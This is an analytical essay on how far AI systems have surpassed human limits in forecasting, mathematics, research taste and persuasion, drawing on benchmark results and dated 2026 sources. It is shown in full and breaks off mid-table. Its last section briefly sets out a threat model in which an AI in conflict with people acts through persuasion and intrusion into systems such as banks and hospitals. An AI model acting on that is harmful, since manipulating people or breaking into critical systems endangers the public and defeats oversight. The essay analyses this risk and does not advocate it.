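If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability f, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where lower is better. The first term is error that no forecaster can avoid, and the second comes from the error in her estimate. If a coup has a 10% chance of happening, the best possible expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A forecaster who says 20% can expect to score 0.10. Her score is close to the best possible, but her estimate is twice the true probability, and an insurer who relied on it would charge twice what the risk justified.

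Noticing a mistake of this size also takes a lot of questions. Her score is 0.17 better than a perfect forecaster's if the coup happens and 0.03 worse if it doesn't, so luck can easily outweigh the average difference of 0.01. She would have to answer about 144 independent questions of the same kind before that difference reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

Nobody knows the lowest achievable score for real political questions, because each event happens only once and its true chance can't be observed. That score also depends on what the forecaster knows. If half the events in a set of questions have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, a forecaster who can't tell them apart can do no better than say 50% every time, which scores 0.25. One who can tell them apart scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as their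 probabilities imply, so good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster is near the limit.

Human forecasters could therefore be close to the best accuracy possible with the information they normally read, but far from what is possible with everything on the public record. Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives two examples in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans to answer another. De Neufville says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

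### What ForecastBench measured

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts of world events were among the most accurate. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. Every two weeks, the AI systems receive 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices or counts of riots. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One example is whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date.

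When a question is about the future, a language model can't already know the outcome from its training or find it in a search. Earlier claims that AI had caught up were weaker because several teams had tested their systems on past events, where the model may have had that advantage. One such system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers acknowledged that some search results, by their estimate only 1.65%, contained information from after the forecast date. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, concluded in *AI Forecasting in 2026* that such tests had not been rigorous enough to establish parity.

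The superforecasters answered their ForecastBench questions in July 2024. Later AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. It measures the difficulty of market questions by the market's own Brier score, and estimates the difficulty of dataset questions statistically from how all the forecasters did.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that in October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 (lower is better) and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The median forecast from members of the public fell from second place a year earlier to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues calculated that the superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement over always forecasting 50%, and GPT-4.5 60%. But these percentages assume that a perfect score of zero is achievable.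 The other two rows of the table use invented values for the lowest achievable score to show how much the answer depends on that assumption.

| Lowest achievable score | Superforecasters' share of the possible improvement | GPT-4.5's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 60% |
| 0.04 | 80% | 71% |
| 0.07 | 94% | 83% |

The superforecasters would have little room to improve if the floor were 0.07, but half of their remaining error would be avoidable if it were 0.04. Their score alone isn't enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

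Bastani and colleagues expected AI to catch up with the superforecasters around November 2026 if progress continued in a straight line, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. It took slightly less time. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the evidence that they had caught up was weaker.

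Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute thinks these questions are the better test of judgement, because many of them concern unusual events with little data. But the institute described the results as more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI being ahead of them.

Cassi's method is fairly similar to what a diligent person might do. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model assess their reasoning. On market questions, it then compares its forecast with the market price, and if the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that this last step improved the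 score of a late 2025 version by nearly 0.01. The gap between the superforecasters and the best AI systems was 0.017 at that time.

### Was the comparison fair to the humans?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It has an obvious commercial interest, but some of its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human score dates from July 2024, while AI systems had two more years to improve. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, which experiments have found do better than individuals. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was specifically about teams.

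The objection to the frozen score would be more serious if the 2024 questions had been unusually hard or easy in a way the adjustment missed. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked this for market questions and found that differences in how certain the markets were would have changed the superforecasters' adjusted score by only about 0.0006. The small sample is a bigger problem, because only 57 of the market questions the superforecasters answered had resolved by August 2026.

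Another objection is that AI developers can keep entering new systems. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* expected that one would eventually beat the human score by chance. Dominus compared 527 entries with market prices and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. After correcting for the number of tests, none was demonstrably more accurate. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast were, but about two such results would be expected by chance.

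Dominus thinks these two results should be taken more seriously than that, because other people had singled both out before the analysis. This is a good defence of the superforecasters' result, but it is weak for Cassi's because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi for already doing well on the same leaderboard.

AI systems can also score well by copying market prices. ForecastBench's prompts usually include the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions, and that the correlation between its forecasts and the prices was 0.994. A system that copies prices relies on the judgement of the people who traded in the market, so its score is weak evidence of its own ability.

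Dominus measured how well a forecaster could do by copying prices, using the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In August 2026 a forecaster who copied every price would have scored about 70.9. The institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 after seeing it, so they would have done better to copy it exactly. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so copying can't explain how Cassi matched them, and its system either added something to the price or was lucky.

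Market prices are not the limit of accuracy either. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts from the company's own superforecasters with those from Polymarket, a large prediction market, for 16 US Senate races on the day before the election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower is better. One race was still undecided, and the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130 if it went the other way from what was assumed. The superforecasters gave several winning Democrats a higher chance than the market did. But candidates of the same party tend to do well or badly together, so 16 races provide far fewer than 16 independent tests.

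Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times comparison of forecasts for US interest rates, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to the company, its superforecasters have consistently done better than the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, compared with the market's estimate in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates, so they scored 0, compared with about 0.006 for a forecast of 92%. If the Fed had not cut rates, they would have scored 1, the worst possible result. A few correct forecasts of 100% are weak evidence of skill, because an overconfident forecaster would have made them too.

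A new comparison could resolve several of these objections. The Forecasting Research Institute promised another round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but appears not to have published results by early December.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids relying on an old human score by having people and forecasting bots answer the same questions in the same months. A forecasting bot is an AI system that researches questions and gives probabilities without human help. In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, chosen from the best on the platform, answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

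It picked the ten best bots by their results on the questions that the professionals did not answer. A bot therefore could not get into the team by being lucky on the questions that counted. Metaculus then combined the forecasts within each team, using the median for yes-or-no questions. On those questions, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability/professionals' probability),

where each probability is the one the team gave to the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave it 50% and the bots gave it 41%, the bots score about −20. Zero means that the two teams did equally well.

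| Contest | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement in the first four contests, but almost the whole gap had disappeared by the spring of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an even closer result for the summer. The p-value was 0.935, so there was practically no evidence that either team was better. The change from spring to summer was also well within what chance would produce.

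These contests are still too small to show that the teams are equally good. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score. If the professionals correctly gave a series of events a 10% chance and the bots gave them 20%, the bots would score about −3.7 on average. That is inside the interval, so the spring contest can't rule out a gap that large.

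The individual rankings were less favourable to the bots than the team scores. In spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. In summer only four did, though professionals still took six of the top ten places. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team in spring, so combining forecasts helped the bots a lot. It plausibly helps because some of their mistakes are careless ones that a median removes. *AI Forecasting in 2026* mentions bots that treated an open question as already settled, and one that lost 80 points on a single question because it got the units wrong. But adding weak bots lowered the score, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

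These mistakes also suggest that individual bots could improve without understanding politics any better. De Neufville says the bots also can't open some web pages that people can read. A year earlier, he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, and still some way from their own limit.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to both people and bots, suggest the same. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. On 20 August, with the summer tournament still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. Luck plays a large part in these rankings. Of the ten leading humans in spring, only two were also in the top ten when Alexander looked at the summer standings in July.

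### Have forecasters reached a ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people, and so far it has only matched human performance. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be, which is premature for forecasting. But the current tie gives their prediction little support, because a system that is improving quickly would also match people before surpassing them.

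As with chess engines, a slowdown in progress near the human level would suggest that people are close to the limit. ForecastBench showed no sign of a slowdown before models reached parity with the superforecasters. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. Systems run in October 2025 trailed the superforecasters by 0.017, but for a system entered the following May, the gap was too small to detect. Some of that may be luck, given how many systems entered. On Metaculus, the tiny change between spring and summer could mean that progress has stalled, or it could be noise.

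Disagreement between equally good forecasters can also reveal room for improvement. If two forecasters say f and g, the average of their forecasts satisfies

score of the average = average of their scores − (f − g)²/4.

If two forecasters have the same Brier score over many questions, but their forecasts differ by ten percentage points on every question, the average of their forecasts would score 0.0025 better than either. Neither forecaster can have been at the limit, because each had room to improve by at least 0.0025. Calculating this minimum doesn't require knowing the true probabilities.

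The minimum seems small for the Metaculus teams. The width of the spring confidence interval implies that the head-to-head score typically varied by about 18 points from one question to the next. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, the average of the two teams' forecasts would then have scored only about 0.4 points above the midpoint of their scores. The professionals beat that midpoint by more, so this gain doesn't prove that the professionals could have done better. But this method can't detect mistakes that both teams make, and the teams read much the same news.

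Forecasts of AI progress seem to contain such a shared mistake. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. Early in the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous mathematics problems, before the end of the year. AI solved one within months. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20. But when the errors keep going in the same direction, forecasters could reduce them by expecting faster progress. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem here. AI is also an unusual field, so a bias in forecasts about it doesn't show that forecasts about elections are biased.

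Almost all of these results concern questions about whether something will happen. A government choosing a policy needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely a recession is if it raises a tax. AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025, and the experts Alexander spoke to think they are still behind the best superforecasters. Human accuracy on these questions is also harder to check, because nobody observes what would have happened under the other policy.

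The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building a civilisation, to get around this. Researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on as many times as they like. Counting how often each outcome follows gives them a good estimate of its true probability. For any forecast about the game, they could then calculate both the irreducible error and the forecaster's own error. This could show whether very good forecasters come close to the irreducible error in Freeciv, though it wouldn't reveal how large that error is for real elections.

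### What would count as a plateau?

Alexander's test can mislead because scores can level off while forecasts are still getting better. Suppose a system's probabilities are off by 20 percentage points. Halving that error improves its Brier score by 0.03, halving it again by 0.0075, and halving it a third time by less than 0.002. A system that halved its error every year would eventually seem to have stopped improving, although its estimates of small risks could still be getting much more useful.

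Bots might also stop at the human level because they rely on human forecasts. A bot that moves its answers towards the market price will tend to stay near the market's accuracy even if a better forecast is possible. A plateau would be convincing evidence of a limit only if it appeared in bots that don't use market prices and lasted through several generations of models that kept improving at other tasks. Bots with different methods and sources would also have to make nearly the same forecasts. If the average of their forecasts were still more accurate than each bot's own, they would not have reached the limit.

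Even a real plateau in forecasting would be weaker evidence about other skills than Alexander suggests. Some forecasting error is irreducible because outcomes depend partly on chance, which doesn't limit a mathematician looking for a proof in the same way. AI could therefore stop near the human level at forecasting and still go far beyond it at finding proofs.

Bots would need to clearly beat professional teams in more than one contest on future events to show that humans are not near the limit. The variation in the spring results suggests that a contest needs about 330 questions for a two-point lead to reach twice its standard error. With 99 questions, the lead would have to be nearly four points. Trading profits would be less direct evidence, because a bot can earn them by betting more often than a person as well as more accurately.

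The organisers would also have to say what help the humans may use. Professionals already do research with AI, and *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved people's forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. If professionals kept level with bots only by adopting the bots' answers, the result would not measure the professionals' own ability. It would still fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about people with simple tools, as long as the bots count as simple tools.

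None of the contests so far has tested the newest models. Metaculus's summer contest ran until early September 2026, according to its *FutureEval*. ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on the ARC-AGI puzzles, dates its first results for Google's Gemini 4 to 13 October, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November and for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 to 17 November. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it ranks a new entry on its main leaderboard, so a bot that started using GPT-6.2 on 17 November could not appear there before January 2027.

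## How much had humans left undone in mathematics, science and engineering?

Luck affects every comparison between forecasters, but not whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians also keep lists of questions they have tried and failed to answer, some for more than a century. Each time an AI system answers one, it shows that the best human performance had been below what was possible. There was little such evidence before 2026, and there is now a great deal.

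| Problem | Year posed | Answer | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | False | May |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | False in three or more dimensions | July |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | True | October |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | True | November |

In September, an OpenAI model also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems, only one of which had been solved before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

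The largest set of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, which would pay an expert for a few days at most.

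Work on the Riemann hypothesis advanced quickly between August and November. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip, and Riemann conjectured that they lie on its centre line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a research version of Claude raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, OpenAI's model ruled out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on each side, where people had only been able to rule out a sliver that narrows higher up the strip. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a complete proof that he and Claude had found.

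Alpöge chose a simpler setting to start the search in and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The result is therefore evidence of what a mathematician can do with an AI system, not what the system can do alone. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version exceeded 250,000 pages. Someone who read a page every ten minutes, eight hours a day, would need more than 14 years to finish. A much shorter proof may exist, so this length doesn't show that the subject is beyond human understanding.

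### New ideas or longer searches?

Experts can fail to solve a problem because they lack a necessary idea, or because they have the ideas but not enough time to try every combination. The second kind of failure still leaves room above human ability, but people could close some of that gap by working longer or dividing up the search.

In the unit distance problem, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a way to rescale the grid that does slightly better:

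number of pairs = n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ stays the same however large n becomes. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Since 1984 mathematicians have known that the exponent cannot exceed 4/3, so there may be a lot of room left.

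Erdős's grid is based on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and so produce more pairs at the right distance. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that specialists in algebraic number theory already knew the tools the proof needed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). But the number theorist Arul Shankar credited it with original ideas.

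People could probably have found this counterexample, but they hadn't neglected the problem. Noga Alon, a leading expert, believes that every mathematician in the field had thought about it. Most of them expected the conjecture to be true, and a proof would have been more valuable than a counterexample, so they had two reasons to look for a proof instead. Few of them were likely to also know the relevant number theory. After the model found the counterexample, people substantially improved on its result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Professional Go players had likewise learned from moves they had never found themselves.

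The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. According to the conjecture, if such a formula never gives the same output for two different inputs that are very close together, it never gives the same output for any two different inputs. Claude Fable helped to find a formula in three variables that meets this condition but gives the same output for three different inputs. Anyone can check this in minutes. Two of the inputs, (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), both give (−1/4, 0, 0).

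Finding the formula was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that a typical formula of this kind has 120 adjustable coefficients for each output and would have to satisfy 1,299 equations at once, so he thinks brute force would be very unlikely to find one. He also explains why the formula works. A cubic polynomial is usually the product of three linear factors, so it can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic in three ways. A formula that multiplies the two parts therefore gives the same output for three different inputs. The idea is simple enough to teach, yet nobody had used it to disprove the conjecture in more than 80 years.

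The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to contain the most original idea of the three. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the manuscript horribly written but said it introduces a "completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information so that a simple test can detect errors. The code differs from the two that researchers had relied on, and she still thinks a more natural proof may exist.

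However, people were also making progress on this problem. After hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof in September, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). Humans might have proved the conjecture within a few years or decades, so the AI proof shows only that they were slower than they needed to be.

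### What the unsolved problems show

OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems for the October release, made progress on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. The number of attempts matters because a company that publishes only its successes can make any success rate look high. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* presents its fixed list of open problems as a way to make the number of problems attempted known. The success rate also depends on which problems are chosen, since an earlier OpenAI announcement reported success on 45% of problems.

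Lists of open problems are biased against humans too, because they leave out the problems people have already solved. They are like an exam made up only of the questions one student got wrong. A second student who answers a few of them correctly shows that the first could have done better, but may still be weaker overall.

The First Proof test has the opposite bias. Its organisers, a group of mathematicians, choose research problems that people have already solved without publishing the solutions, so an AI system cannot look them up. In October they set ten such problems, each with a human proof of at most 12 pages (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Every system had 24 hours and no human help, and about 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

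| System | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, which combines several companies' models | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| Humanize, based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. But the human score is 10 out of 10 by design, so this test cannot show any room above the best humans. The human solutions came from specialists who chose their own problems and had no time limit. Probably no single mathematician could have solved nine problems from such different fields in a day. The systems were therefore probably better than an individual expert and slightly worse than the whole profession.

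Some of the AI systems' advantage is stamina. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in the previous round, an AI system completed a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. The systems' weaknesses were in writing and scholarship. In October, the experts judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

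The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no progress do not show the limit of what can be solved either. Some may need a better model or more computing, and some may have no proof at all. The October release included only a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI obtained with a special procedure. Alpöge announced the full proof about six weeks later.

### Limits that mathematicians can prove

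More intelligence cannot produce a fast method where none exists. Researchers have located this limit exactly for a puzzle called Max-Cut. The task is to divide a set of points joined by links into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, at most two of the three links can do so. There are about 6 × 10^29 ways to divide 100 points, far too many for any computer to check.

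Max-Cut is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. An efficient exact method for Max-Cut would therefore give an efficient method for every problem in NP, including thousands in scheduling, packing and circuit design. This would mean that P equals NP, which hardly any expert believes.

People can still look for a method that always gets close to the best division. If they assign each point by tossing a coin, they cut half the links on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that does much better. A computer first places the points on a many-dimensional sphere so that linked points are as far apart as possible, which it can do efficiently. It then slices the sphere in half at random, and each half becomes a group. For two linked points separated by an angle θ,

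chance that the slice cuts the link = θ/π

link's score in the first step = (1 − cos θ)/2.

The total score in the first step is at least as high as the number of links cut by the best possible division, because one way to place the points is to put that division's two groups at opposite ends of the sphere. The chance of a cut is smallest relative to the score at an angle of about 134 degrees, where the chance is 0.742 and the score is 0.845, a ratio of about 0.878. The method therefore cuts, on average, at least 87.8% as many links as the best division.

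Johan Håstad had proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 16/17 of the optimum, or about 94%, but nobody knew whether a better method could guarantee something between 87.8% and 94%. In 2004 other researchers showed that guaranteeing more than 87.8% is also NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many rules, each of which links two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Roughly, it claims that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which only a small fraction can.

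An AI system has now proved the conjecture, which means that achieving any guarantee better than about 0.878 is NP-hard. According to Moshkovitz, OpenAI's model also proved this limit directly, without using the conjecture. So the same series of results that showed how much people had missed in mathematics also showed that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can improve on the guarantee Goemans and Williamson achieved in 1995.

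In November, AI also proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof rules out one type of speed-up from quantum computers, for yes-or-no questions about enormous amounts of random data. Most experts had not expected that speed-up to exist.

### Why hard problems can have easy cases

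The limit of 0.878 applies to a guarantee that covers every possible network, including ones designed to defeat the method. Ordinary networks are often much easier. When Goemans and Williamson tried their method on several types of random network, it usually came within 4% of the best division. A more intelligent system could still find better answers for the networks a particular company cares about, even though nobody can improve the general guarantee. NP-hardness describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so a computer can still solve small cases exactly. Cryptographers need problems that stay hard in nearly every case, which NP-hardness alone doesn't ensure.

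The travelling-salesman problem, another NP-hard task, is to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. In 2006 a team of researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. An exact solution is hard to guarantee, but on a flat map an efficient method can get as close to the shortest route as its user likes, with no barrier at 88% or 99%. The work increases steeply with the precision.

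People are good at finding short routes through a small number of points. There are 181,440 possible routes through 10 points and about 6 × 10^16 through 20. In 1996 the psychologists James MacGregor and Tom Ormerod gave people maps with 10 or 20 points and asked them to draw the shortest route by eye. Their routes were typically only a few per cent longer than the shortest one. In later experiments with up to 120 points, the gap grew to roughly 10 per cent.

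This probably reflects how well people see shapes, since the shortest route on a flat map never crosses itself and tends to look tidy. People would do much worse with a table of distances and no map. Shortening routes by even a few per cent would save a lot of fuel for a delivery company with thousands of vans.

Physical limits in engineering depend on how narrowly someone defines the task. The best silicon solar cells turn about 28% of sunlight into electricity, close to the physical limit of about 29% for an ordinary silicon cell. Cells that stack several materials and concentrate the light have already passed 47%, and the theoretical limit for such designs is above 80%.

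### How much better are the constructions that machines find?

Many problems in mathematics and engineering have only a best design so far, not a final answer. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system built for such problems, in May 2025. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a computer program, a second program scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

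DeepMind first tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested it on 67 in a larger study later that year (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

| Study | Problems | Improved on the best known | Matched it | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 50 | About 20% | About 75% | About 5% |
| November 2025 | 67 | 34% | 54% | 12% |

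Most of the improvements were small. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593 for the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11-dimensional space. It also raised the record from 2.634 to 2.635 for the combined radius of 26 circles packed into a square. Gómez-Serrano thinks an expert could have obtained any single result in his study with a few months of work. The practical gains were also small in percentage terms, though valuable at Google's size. A better way to assign jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity, and faster code cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%.

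A search that keeps making small changes to programs can get stuck near the designs people already know, so its results can be misleading about how close people were to the best possible constructions. Multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers, is an example. The ordinary method takes n³ multiplications for two tables with n rows. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 49 multiplications for tables with four rows, instead of 64, and AlphaEvolve reduced this to 48. Applying the new method repeatedly to larger tables lowers the exponent of n from 2.807 to 2.792.

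Theorists had by then reached an exponent of about 2.373 with other techniques, and progress had slowed to changes in the third decimal place or beyond. OpenAI's October release brought it down to 2.25 by what Aaronson calls a completely different approach. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer has n² entries and a computer has to write them all down. The new method therefore covered a third of the distance between the best human result and the lowest conceivable one:

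(2.373 − 2.25)/(2.373 − 2) = 0.33.

Years of tiny improvements were approaching the limit of one family of methods, though they had seemed to be approaching the limit of any method. The true minimum is unknown but lies between 2 and 2.25.

A large improvement in theory can be worthless in practice. The same release includes a method for multiplying whole numbers that breaks a barrier dating from the 1960s. The old methods take about n log n steps for numbers with n digits, and the new one reduces the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. If the methods were otherwise equally fast, the new one would save about ten microseconds in a year of multiplying billion-digit numbers. In an update to *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected some of the ideas to have practical value once people understood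 them.

### Can machines choose what to research?

In an open problem, the question is already set, but scientists also have to decide which questions to ask and which experiments to run. Researchers often call this skill taste, and experienced humans might be hard to beat at it. Two tests from 2026 appear to have produced opposite results on this.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran them. Compared with the best expert attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, needing only about 43% as much for the same progress.

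This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best of these experts less than four months before Opus 5.5. Progress showed no sign of slowing at the human level, as was also true in chess. But eight tasks are a small sample, and AI research gives quick numerical feedback that many sciences lack. If the ability to get by with fewer experiments carries over to other sciences, it would be even more useful in laboratories where each experiment takes weeks.

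*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead tested whether models could judge research before it was done, by having them choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs on AI safety. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from that. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so progress on other tasks had not helped with this one.

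Feedback may explain much of the difference between the two tests' results. In *TasteVal*, a model with a poor idea could see the result and try something else. In *TASTE*, it had to predict how good a project would be from a description alone, which is closer to what a grant committee does. People who have watched many projects succeed or fail may have learned things about making these predictions that they seldom write down, which would leave models little to learn from.

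*TASTE* also cannot show whether a system has better judgement than the experts, because it treats their preferences as the correct answers. Other experts would apparently disagree with those preferences about a quarter of the time. A system better than any expert at recognising valuable research would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them. The current models' low scores probably reflect poor judgement, since nobody has shown that the proposals they prefer turn out better. To find out how much room there is above human judgement, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results, which could take years.

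## How much room is there in persuasion and in computer security?

In a conflict with people, the skills that would matter most to an AI system are probably persuasion and breaking into computers, because a program has to act through people or through machines, including the systems that run banks, hospitals and power stations. Unlike finding a better proof or a shorter delivery route, both tasks are competitive. A persuader faces rivals and a listener who may resist, and an intruder faces whoever defends the system.

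People have practised persuasion for thousands of years and can often see at once whether it is working, so they might well be near the limit. But nobody knows how far the best possible argument could move someone, so researchers can only look for room above human ability by testing whether any persuader does better than the best people.

### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade a total of 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about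 something non-political. The table shows how much further each type of persuader moved people's ratings than that chat did.

| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Average shift, in points |
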